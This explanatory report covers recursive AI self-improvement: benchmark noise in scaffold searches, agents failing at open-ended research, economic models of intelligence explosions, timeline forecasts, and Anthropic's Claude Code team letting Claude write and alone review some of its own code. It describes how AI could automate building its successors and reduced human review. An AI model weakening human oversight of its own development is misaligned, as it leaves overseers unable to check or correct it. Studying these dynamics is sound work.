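A typical Meta-Harness search tests about 60 scaffolds. Running each scaffold once on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2 takes 60 × 89 = 5,340 runs. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports median costs of $0.44 to $2.47 per run for four agents near the top of that benchmark's leaderboard. At those prices, the whole search would cost roughly $2,300 to $13,200. The actual cost would probably be higher, because a few long runs cost far more than the median.

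In *Mid-Harness* (2026), a small model took a median of 10.5 minutes per task on the updated version of the benchmark, and an hour on the longest task. At the median time, 5,340 runs would take 39 days one after another. With enough machines, all 89 tasks can run at once, so testing a scaffold takes only as long as the slowest task. The ten rounds of *Agentic Harness Engineering* took about 32 hours, or about three hours a round. On short tasks, a company can therefore test faster by paying for more machines, and the cost is small for a frontier developer.

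One attempt per task is a rough test, though. The benchmark's leaderboard uses five, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). Testing all 60 scaffolds that way would take 26,700 runs and cost about $12,000 to $66,000.

Lee and colleagues recommend saving money by using a small set of hard tasks, such as those the starting scaffold gets wrong. This can mislead, because an agent that solves a task half the time may fail it once, which puts the task in the set, and then solve it on the next attempt with no change to the scaffold. The starting scaffold therefore needs a fresh score on the chosen tasks before anyone compares a new scaffold with it.

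### The luck of the best score

As noted earlier, ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by as much as six points. A random error with a standard deviation of about 2 points would produce a spread like that. Now suppose that a search tests 60 scaffolds that are all equally good, and that each score has an error of this size. The highest of 60 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.32 standard deviations above the mean. The best scaffold will therefore look about

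$$2.32 \times 2 \approx 4.6$$

points better than it is, although the search has found nothing.

Usually the scaffolds do differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to this case. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the scaffolds' true quality, *e* that of the measurement error, and *κ* the 2.32 from above. Then the winner's average lead over the typical candidate splits into a real part and a lucky part:

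$$\text{real} = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa \qquad\qquad \text{luck} = \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa$$

With 60 scaffolds and an error of 2 points, this gives:

| True spread between scaffolds | Measured lead of the winner | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 10.4 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 points | 6.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 point | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |

Early in a search, when some scaffolds have a basic tool and others lack it, noise in the test scores does little harm. Later, when the remaining differences are small, the top-scoring scaffold still seems to lead by about five points, mostly because of luck.

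Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. When the loop chose between instructions using 16 test items, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When a newer model started from an already good instruction and used 16 items, its measured gains on two of the tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, while its real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

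A noisy test did not always slow real progress. With GEPA, the prompt optimiser described earlier, the true gain on question sorting was about 19 points whether prompts were tested on 16 or 256 items. Testing on 16 items overstated the gain at 38.8 points, but each test used so little of the budget that GEPA could try far more prompts. None of these tasks involved an agent working over many steps, and agent runs vary more from one attempt to the next, which would tend to make the overstatement larger.

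### Proving a small gain

How many repetitions would it take to tell apart two scaffolds that really differ by 2 points? If each score has an error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has an error of 2√2, or about 2.8. Repeating both tests *n* times divides that by √*n*. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each scaffold needs

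$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,e^2}{\delta^2}$$

full passes over the benchmark. The table applies this to the 89 tasks, at the prices that Dong and colleagues found.

| True difference | Passes per scaffold | Runs for the pair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4 | 712 | $300–1,800 |
| 2 points | 16 | 2,848 | $1,300–7,000 |
| 1 point | 63 | 11,214 | $4,900–27,700 |
| 0.5 points | 251 | 44,678 | $19,700–110,400 |

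An error of 2 points is probably too low for a single pass over so few tasks. If the agent had a 50% chance of solving each of 30 of the 89 tasks and always solved or always failed the rest, the error would be 3.1 points, and distinguishing scaffolds 2 points apart would take 38 passes each instead of 16.

When the gain from each change halves, confirming it takes four times as many runs. The same progress also requires twice as many gains, so each point of improvement takes eight times as many runs to confirm. The model designing the scaffolds would have to improve very quickly to make up for that.

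Repeating the runs averages out the random variation between them, but it doesn't remove the chance involved in which tasks were chosen or prevent overfitting. Dong and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified, with its 500 tasks, can reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more between agents, while its current top ten lie within 3.6 points of one another. The grading also introduces errors. For the median agent, stricter tests reject 17.7 per cent of the fixes that the benchmark had accepted.

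### Accepting changes without proof

A loop could keep whichever scaffold scores higher, without proving that every gain is real, and rely on most of those choices being right. If two scaffolds differ by 2 points and each is tested once, the better one scores higher 76 per cent of the time.

The trouble is that most proposed changes may be bad. In Hu and Tang's loops, only 4 to 39 per cent of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements. Suppose that one proposal in five makes an agent 1 point better and the other four make it 1 point worse. With one pass for each scaffold, the loop accepts 64 per cent of the good changes and 36 per cent of the bad ones. The average effect of a proposal is then

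$$0.2 \times 0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.36 \approx -0.16$$

points, so the agent slowly gets worse while every accepted change looks like progress. With 16 passes each, the loop accepts 92 per cent of the good changes and 8 per cent of the bad ones, and the average becomes +0.12. In this example, cheap testing makes the loop run backwards.

Hu and Tang did not reliably see such a decline. On the bank messages, the reported gain for loops with 16 items was 12.5 points, but their final accuracy was 0.6 points below where it started, which is indistinguishable from no change. One possible reason is that their loops reused the same test items, so an instruction that won by luck kept its lucky score and was hard to replace with either a worse instruction or a better one. If a loop never retested the winner among the scaffolds above, a winner whose score was 4.6 points too high by luck would survive nine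 out of ten challenges from a scaffold that is truly 2 points better.

Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting changes, but none reliably did better over a whole run than keeping the higher-scoring version. Scoring the first and latest instructions separately on 64 unused items removed the exaggeration in the reported gain on average. This used a tenth of the loop's testing budget, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. Such a check can detect when a reported 15-point gain is not real, but it can't show whether the last few rounds helped.

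### Longer tasks

As agents improve, short tasks become too easy to show differences between them, so testing has to move to longer ones. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to three hours for each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a faulty climate-data pipeline or reproducing a published experiment. Averaged over 15 models, a task took 94 minutes of model time and cost $48.

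The best model, GPT-6 Astra, cost $397 a task, or about $30,600 for one pass (one attempt at every task). Searching over 60 scaffolds with one pass each would cost $1.8 million, and running 16 passes on each of just two scaffolds would cost almost $1 million. These estimates are upper limits because they ignore the discounts providers give for text a model has already processed. A pass with Hunyuan hy4 cost only $285, but it solved 15 tasks, compared with 37 for Astra.

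Between 83 and 99 per cent of the cost of running each model went on tasks it never solved. The third hour of each run accounted for half the total cost and a fifth of the solutions. Stopping every run after an hour would save about 80 per cent of the cost, but Hunyuan hy4, which works slowly, would drop from fourth place to ninth. A loop that used the shorter test would favour scaffolds that finish early over those that keep an agent working productively for a long time, which is what the longer tasks are meant to measure.

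Spending more money also can't shorten a single run. Twenty rounds of three-hour tasks take at least 60 hours, no matter how many machines are available, and twenty rounds of week-long tasks would take 20 weeks.

### Learning more from each run

Some of this testing is avoidable, because most benchmarks throw away information. In one TerminalBench-2 task, the agent has to speed up a database query. The test times the query, compares the time with a threshold and then discards it. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks work this way. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the top ten models tie if each run is marked pass or fail against the median human. The contest scores from the same runs separate them into three groups. But on benchmarks where pass or fail still distinguished the models, credit for beating the reference solution added little.

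Partial credit also makes failed runs informative. Li and colleagues included 30 tasks in which the agent must reproduce a program's behaviour from examples. The average score is 0.22 when only complete success counts and 0.65 with credit for intermediate progress. A scaffold search could use partial scores to measure an agent's progress well before it finishes a task, though a scaffold that raises partial scores might not produce more finished work.

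Another approach is to test less often. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent revises its own code using records of the difficulties it had in earlier revisions, such as trouble inspecting files or checking an edit, without running each new version on a benchmark. The method produced competitive agents, with tools that later proved useful on ordinary tasks. Choosing between the finished agents still requires testing, and it is unclear how consistently repeated searches would produce these gains.

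### Research without an automatic score

All of these methods depend on a program that can grade the result, and no such program exists for much of AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

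Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw. It had six days to write a paper worthy of the conference, with $3,000 for model use and additional credits for graphics processors. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research. Both reviewers rejected the papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

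The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not work. The paper's reviewer called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

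Before these runs, the team did two pilot runs on the same questions with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off. The agents skimmed the literature and wrote unreadable papers. The researchers first studied the logs themselves. They then gave Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, the pilot results, the full agent log and OpenClaw's documentation, and asked it to edit the scaffold to prevent the same failures.

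Fable 5 made many of the same mistakes as the research agents. It gave far too much weight to a single event and made broad changes to the scaffold because of it. It swapped rules and heuristics throughout for no clear reason, and none of the changes seemed to address the fundamental problems the researchers had found.

In Meta-Harness, the designer also drew strong conclusions from weak evidence in its first rounds, but it received a new score each time, and six failures led it to a different approach. Fable 5 had two pilots to learn from and no score to show whether its conclusions were wrong. Properly testing one of its edits would have taken another six-day run and an expert's review. However, the account of Fable 5's work is brief and covers a single attempt, and the researchers did not measure the edited scaffold against the original.

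### How far the result reaches

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that several of the study's leaders are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, and warn that this could have affected both the design and their reading of the logs. They released the reviews, logs and code so that others can check.

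A weak scaffold could also have caused the failures, so the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent found a better dataset but otherwise failed in much the same way, and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Stronger models have since appeared, so the result applies to the agents of mid-2026.

A more basic objection is that AI progress may not need this kind of research. Developers can measure how fast a model trains, how much it costs to run and how many tasks it solves, and agents are already good at improving such numbers. Kirgis and colleagues mention an experiment in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. They accept that nobody knows how much of frontier development is answering open-ended questions and how much is raising well-defined scores. If it is mostly raising scores, a loop could make a lot of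 progress without being able to write a good paper. People would still have to choose what to measure and notice when a line of work has stopped producing results, the tasks at which these agents were weakest.

AI reviewers might eventually turn open-ended research into a measurable task. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers were poor, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it would accept a good one. One of the outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts. Even expert committees are noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. An AI reviewer as good as such a committee would give the loop another noisy score, on runs that take days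 instead of minutes.

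## When the loop would accelerate and when it would level off

Experiments on self-improving agents have run for a few hundred rounds at most with a fixed model, or for two cycles with retraining. Researchers use mathematical models to estimate where a loop leads after that. The outcome depends mainly on how quickly the gains shrink and how much each gain speeds up the search for the next.

### A fixed model

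Suppose that the first round of a scaffold search adds *g* points to an agent's score, and that each later round adds a fraction *q* of what the round before it added. The total gain is

$$S = g + gq + gq^2 + gq^3 + \dots$$

Everything after the first *g* is *q* times the whole sum, so *S* = *g* + *qS*. If *q* is below 1, this gives

$$S = \frac{g}{1-q}$$

With a first gain of 4 points and a *q* of 0.7, the search can never add more than 4/0.3 ≈ 13.3 points. It adds 11.1 points in five rounds and 13.0 in ten. Halving the length of each round would halve the time needed for these gains but leave the limit unchanged. Raising *q* to 0.9 would raise the limit to 40 points. If the improver got better so quickly that *q* reached 1, the gains could continue until the agent solved every task.

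Gains can also shrink each round while their total grows without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a loop that adds 1/*n* in round *n*. If the first round adds 4 points and later rounds add 4/2, 4/3 and so on, the total is 11.7 points after ten rounds and about 30 after a thousand. Someone with noisy results from only ten rounds could not tell this loop from the one that levels off at 13.3 points.

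Forethought's paper nevertheless argues that a fixed agent is very unlikely to take off by redesigning its own scaffold. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, but scaffolds are a tiny part of what makes an AI good at AI research, so the gains should soon run out if the model stays the same. Consistent with this, AIDE²'s outer loop accepted fewer and fewer rewrites.

### When AI does all the software research

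A loop that also improves the model has more room, but good ideas may still get harder to find. Most recent work describes this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a given stock of chips can do, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. The rate of progress is

$$\dot A = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

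where *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is the return to more research effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If *β* were 0, a fixed number of researchers would improve the software by the same percentage every year. When *β* is positive, that percentage falls as the software gets better.

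Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the number of chips, *C*, times the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\dot A = \delta\,(CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = (\delta C^{\lambda})\, A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With a fixed number of chips, progress is proportional to *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*), and the growth rate (progress divided by *A*) is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Better software supplies more research labour, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ideas to find. Growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows if *λ* is smaller.

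Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*), so it divides the next doubling time by the same number. If *λ* − *β* is 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and if it is −0.2, each takes 1.15 times as long. The table shows how long a series of doublings takes if the first takes a year.

| *λ* − *β* | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
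|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 6.7 years | 20 years | 101 years |

When *λ* − *β* is 0.2, the doubling times shrink geometrically, like the gains above. Their sum is 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years, by which time *A* would be infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity. When *λ* − *β* is −0.2, *A* still grows for ever, but by a smaller percentage each year. A loop that levels off in this sense could still improve software a thousandfold in two decades.

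To find out which case applies, researchers compare how fast effort and efficiency have grown. For the growth rate to stay steady, *L*^*λ* has to rise as fast as *A*^*β*. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, 3^*λ* = 3^*β*, so *λ* equals *β*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Elasticity Institute, uses these figures, which put fully automated software research exactly on the border between accelerating and leveling off.

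However, different estimates of efficiency growth put the loop on different sides of the border. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold growth a year, which counts every stage of development, and another of 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models. If effort triples each year, *λ* is about 2.1 times *β* under the first estimate and 0.37 times *β* under the second.

### Why growth would not become infinite

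Progress comes in steps, because a company has to build and test a better system before that system can help with the next one, but Jones's equation treats progress as continuous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one step the generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every step takes at least a day, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement per step.

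The loop would accelerate if each improvement shortened the time needed for the next, as in a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In his model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The same researchers, running on the faster computers, need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. After four years they would have completed infinitely many doublings. In practice, chips take time to manufacture and AI models take time to train, so at some point the steps would stop getting shorter.

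From then on, if each step still improved the software by the same percentage, growth would again be exponential, but much faster than today. It would later slow as the software approached whatever limit applies. Acceleration would therefore be a phase between slow and fast exponential growth. According to Forethought's paper, this isn't reassuring, because research that ran ten times as fast would deliver a decade of progress every year.

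A minimum generation time also weakens Yudkowsky's prediction that a self-improving AI would either level off or improve explosively, because it can produce steady exponential growth without the exact balance that Jones's equation otherwise requires.

### A fast loop inside a slow one

A round of scaffold search takes hours or days, whereas a new model takes months, so the scaffold loop runs many times during each cycle of the model loop. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the two loops interact.

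Suppose each new model takes 12 months of research, and a scaffold search lasting a few days can make this research 20 per cent faster. The effect depends on what happens to the gain when the next model arrives.

| Scaffold gain | Months needed for each of five models | Fifth model arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| Once only | 10, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 58 months |
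| A fresh 20% for each model, replacing the last | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 months |
| A further 20% for each model, on top of the last | 10, 8.3, 6.9, 5.8, 4.8 | 36 months |

If the gain happens once and the next model makes the scaffold redundant, every later model arrives two months early and nothing else changes. If each model gets a fresh gain, the growth rate is permanently 20 per cent higher, but progress accelerates only if the gains accumulate.

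Even if gains accumulate, progress may not accelerate, because each model may be harder to build than the last. Suppose research speeds up by 20 per cent with each model. If each model takes 15 per cent more research than the last, the time per model still shrinks, by a factor of 1.15/1.2 ≈ 0.96. If each takes 25 per cent more, the time grows by a factor of 1.25/1.2 ≈ 1.04, so progress slows even though every scaffold search succeeds. This is the same comparison between *λ* and *β* as before, with one model as the unit.

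The evidence fits the view that scaffold search gives each new model a separate gain better than the view that gains accumulate from one model to the next. New models have made some older scaffold features unnecessary, and stronger models have not been consistently better at designing small scaffold changes. But Harness-Zero moved a scaffold's behaviour into a model's weights, which is one way gains could accumulate. Nobody has tracked the gain from scaffold search over several generations of models.

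Acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Some of the parts it helps most have limited room for improvement. For example, if the low-level programs that run on AI chips achieve 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. If AI speeds up only such parts, research accelerates until the remaining parts make up most of the cost. Scaffold search seems likely to have such a spurt, since automatic tests make it comparatively easy for AI.

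### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The equation for fully automated research assumes that more labour always helps, but researchers also need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of them might be waiting for chips.

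Economists describe the problem with a formula for how two inputs combine. Let *L* be research labour, *E* the computing power available for experiments and *R* the resulting research effort, with all three equal to 1 today. A simple version is

$$R = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *ρ* measures how easily labour can replace experiments. If *ρ* is −1, this becomes *R* = 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*). With *E* fixed at 1, the term 1/*L* disappears as labour increases, so *R* can never exceed 2. As *ρ* approaches 0, the formula approaches *R* = √(*LE*), which has no limit. The table shows what more labour would achieve with the same chips. The values of *ρ* are again only illustrations.

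| *ρ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, a *ρ* of −0.2 and a *ρ* of 0 give almost the same result, but with a thousand times the labour the results differ threefold. Data from companies whose labour grew only modestly relative to computing are therefore of little use for predicting the effect of a huge increase.

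In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. They fitted two versions of such a formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power research teams get, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both.

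Training may be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study led by Hans Gundlach, which found that software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. If new methods help mainly at larger scales, a company can't get their full benefit without more chips. In an extreme version, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, better software raises capability until *A* reaches 10. Capability then stays at 100, however much the software improves.

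Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth could be explosive despite such limits. Forethought's earlier work on a software intelligence explosion, much of it by Davidson, considers acceleration driven by better software alone. The newer paper adds a second loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

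The simulation assumes full automation of software research, but agents cannot yet do all of that work. Forethought's own objection about generation times also applies to the simulation's singularity, though growth could still be extremely fast without becoming infinite. Still, the result shows that a fixed number of chips is a strong assumption. A company whose models improve can earn more and buy more chips, although building data centres takes much longer than changing software.

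The strength of this economic loop may depend on what AI can do outside research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10 per cent of productivity growth to private research and development, and 50 per cent to investment in equipment and other capital. It concludes that automating ordinary work would add far more to the economy than automating research. If so, an AI that excelled only at AI research would do less to pay for its own expansion than one that could do most office jobs.

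In a note for METR on the dispute, two economists who co-wrote the Elasticity Institute paper said they found no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How strong the loop is now

Today's research is only partly automated, so whether it accelerates depends on how much a better model helps as well as on *λ* and *β*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much help would be enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up with no additional people or chips.

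They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. One point on the index corresponds to roughly 15 per cent more training compute or 15 per cent more efficient software. Since they set *λ* equal to *β*, a 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually makes software 1 per cent more efficient. An extra point of capability can therefore produce another only if it raises research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for that point to produce another, the switch to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

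Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude rose 16 points on the index over the period in question. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold.

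But 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold increase had come with the last eight points, each would have added 4^(1/8) − 1, or 19 per cent, which is above the 15 per cent threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to about 7 per cent under the estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. It could also be higher than 15 per cent, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share is now substantial, research effort has grown faster than they assumed, so each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises.

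The calculation shows that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself on average between early 2025 and mid-2026. It cannot show whether this is still the case, because a modest change in either number would reverse the result.

### Progress that stays narrow

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could improve quickly at tasks that can be graded automatically, such as coding and parts of mathematics, and much more slowly at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but note that it could spread, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

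An agent can improve rapidly on one measure and still lack other abilities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of METR's time horizon, which could in theory become infinite. The agent would then never fail at the kind of task in the benchmark, however long the task was, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which the benchmark doesn't test.

Agents' failure at open-ended research, described in the previous section, is evidence for the same division. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who took part in that study, set out a wider position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that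 a program can check and on open-ended ones. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on capability.

Kirgis and colleagues concede, however, that AI companies may not need open-ended research to speed up their own progress. The point about adaptation is also compatible with a very fast loop, because a company can use a new model in its own research long before the rest of the economy adopts it.

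### Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher

The most prominent forecast of acceleration comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its model predicts when an AI company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI.

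The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how capable an Automated Coder has to be. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the model for having 33 parameters. Changing one of them, which determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032.

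In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had huge weaknesses, and they added two other methods. One uses revenue. The other, their favourite, uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double, and extrapolate. For instance, if uplift is 2 today and the doubling time is six months, uplift will be 3 in six months and 5 in a year. Uplift measures AI's help more directly than a benchmark does, but the method still assumes that the trend continues.

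AI Futures Project's forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, every forecaster in the group thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

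The November change was due to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Others drew weaker conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thought people were partly correcting for having ignored what companies had already told them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, and that METR had measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. A merely narrow acceleration would show up first on such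 tests.

A doubled pace could also come from more than one kind of loop. In the illustration above, a fresh scaffold gain for each model makes progress permanently faster but doesn't keep accelerating it. To show that the loop is accelerating itself, researchers would need to find that the pace keeps rising after they account for added staff and chips. Even then, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, measurements over a limited period can't establish how far the process will go. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising that way, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity.

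Forecasts of automation also differ from forecasts of acceleration. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Such a system would satisfy the assumption of fully automated research, but progress would still slow if *β* were larger than *λ*, or if the successor needed more chips than the company had.

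## What AI companies report about tools that build their own successors

Forecasters depend heavily on what AI companies publish about their own work. Anthropic and OpenAI give the most detail about the loop that produces their coding agents. An agent writes a change to its own scaffold, employees start using the new version, and the problems they run into become the agent's next tasks. From time to time, a new model replaces the old one in the same product.

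### Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Claude Code is built* reported that Claude Code had written 90 per cent of its own code. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026), the product's director of engineering, reported in June that the team now makes every change with Claude's help by default. Fung could not recall an exception in the previous four months. Saying that Claude helps with every change is a weaker claim than saying that Claude writes every change, since help could range from writing a whole feature to correcting one line.

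In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar explain how a change reaches users. Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in the company's Slack channels, can watch a channel for bug reports. When one appears, it writes a fix, submits it as a pull request (a proposed code change) and alerts the engineer who last worked on that part of the code. Another Claude agent reviews the pull request. Claude can also test the change by starting a copy of Claude Code and using it. In July, Claude Tag produced 65 per cent of the pull requests that the product engineering team accepted.

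Anthropic gives new features to its own staff first, and releases a feature to the public only if enough employees use it and keep using it. Part of the test is whether people who use the tool all day want the change. This is harder to game than the benchmark score used to choose changes in the scaffold-search experiments, but it takes longer.

At Anthropic, people still approve every change to the core of the product, including its system prompt, but Claude may be the only reviewer of changes to the outer parts. The team took more than six months to reach this arrangement. At first people reviewed everything, and they stopped only for files where the automatic reviewer had caught every problem. When a faulty change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of tests for the reviewer. Weng wanted the evaluator kept outside the loop, whereas Claude now both writes and reviews some of the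 code, although people decide which files it may approve alone.

The team has also been removing parts of the scaffold. It cut the system prompt by 80 per cent for its newest models, while older models keep the long version. Examples had helped early models but made later ones less inventive, and lists of prohibitions confused them when a user asked for something different. As Weng expected, better models made some of the earlier scaffold work redundant.

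Wu said the team is not fully confident that a given edit to the prompt improves the product. The team runs many tests, mainly to check that nothing gets worse, and writes new ones for behaviors that users dislike, such as stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue.

According to Fung, writing code rarely slows the team down any more, but checking it does. People handle security-sensitive code, legal risk and questions of taste. Plans also go out of date sooner, and a six-month roadmap was obsolete by the third month.

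A better Claude Code helps its engineers build the next version, so the process has the form of a recursive loop, but how much each version speeds up work on the next is unknown. Neither account compares the team's progress with what it would have been with an older version of the tool. New models also kept coming out, so it is hard to separate the scaffold's contribution from the models'.

### Codex

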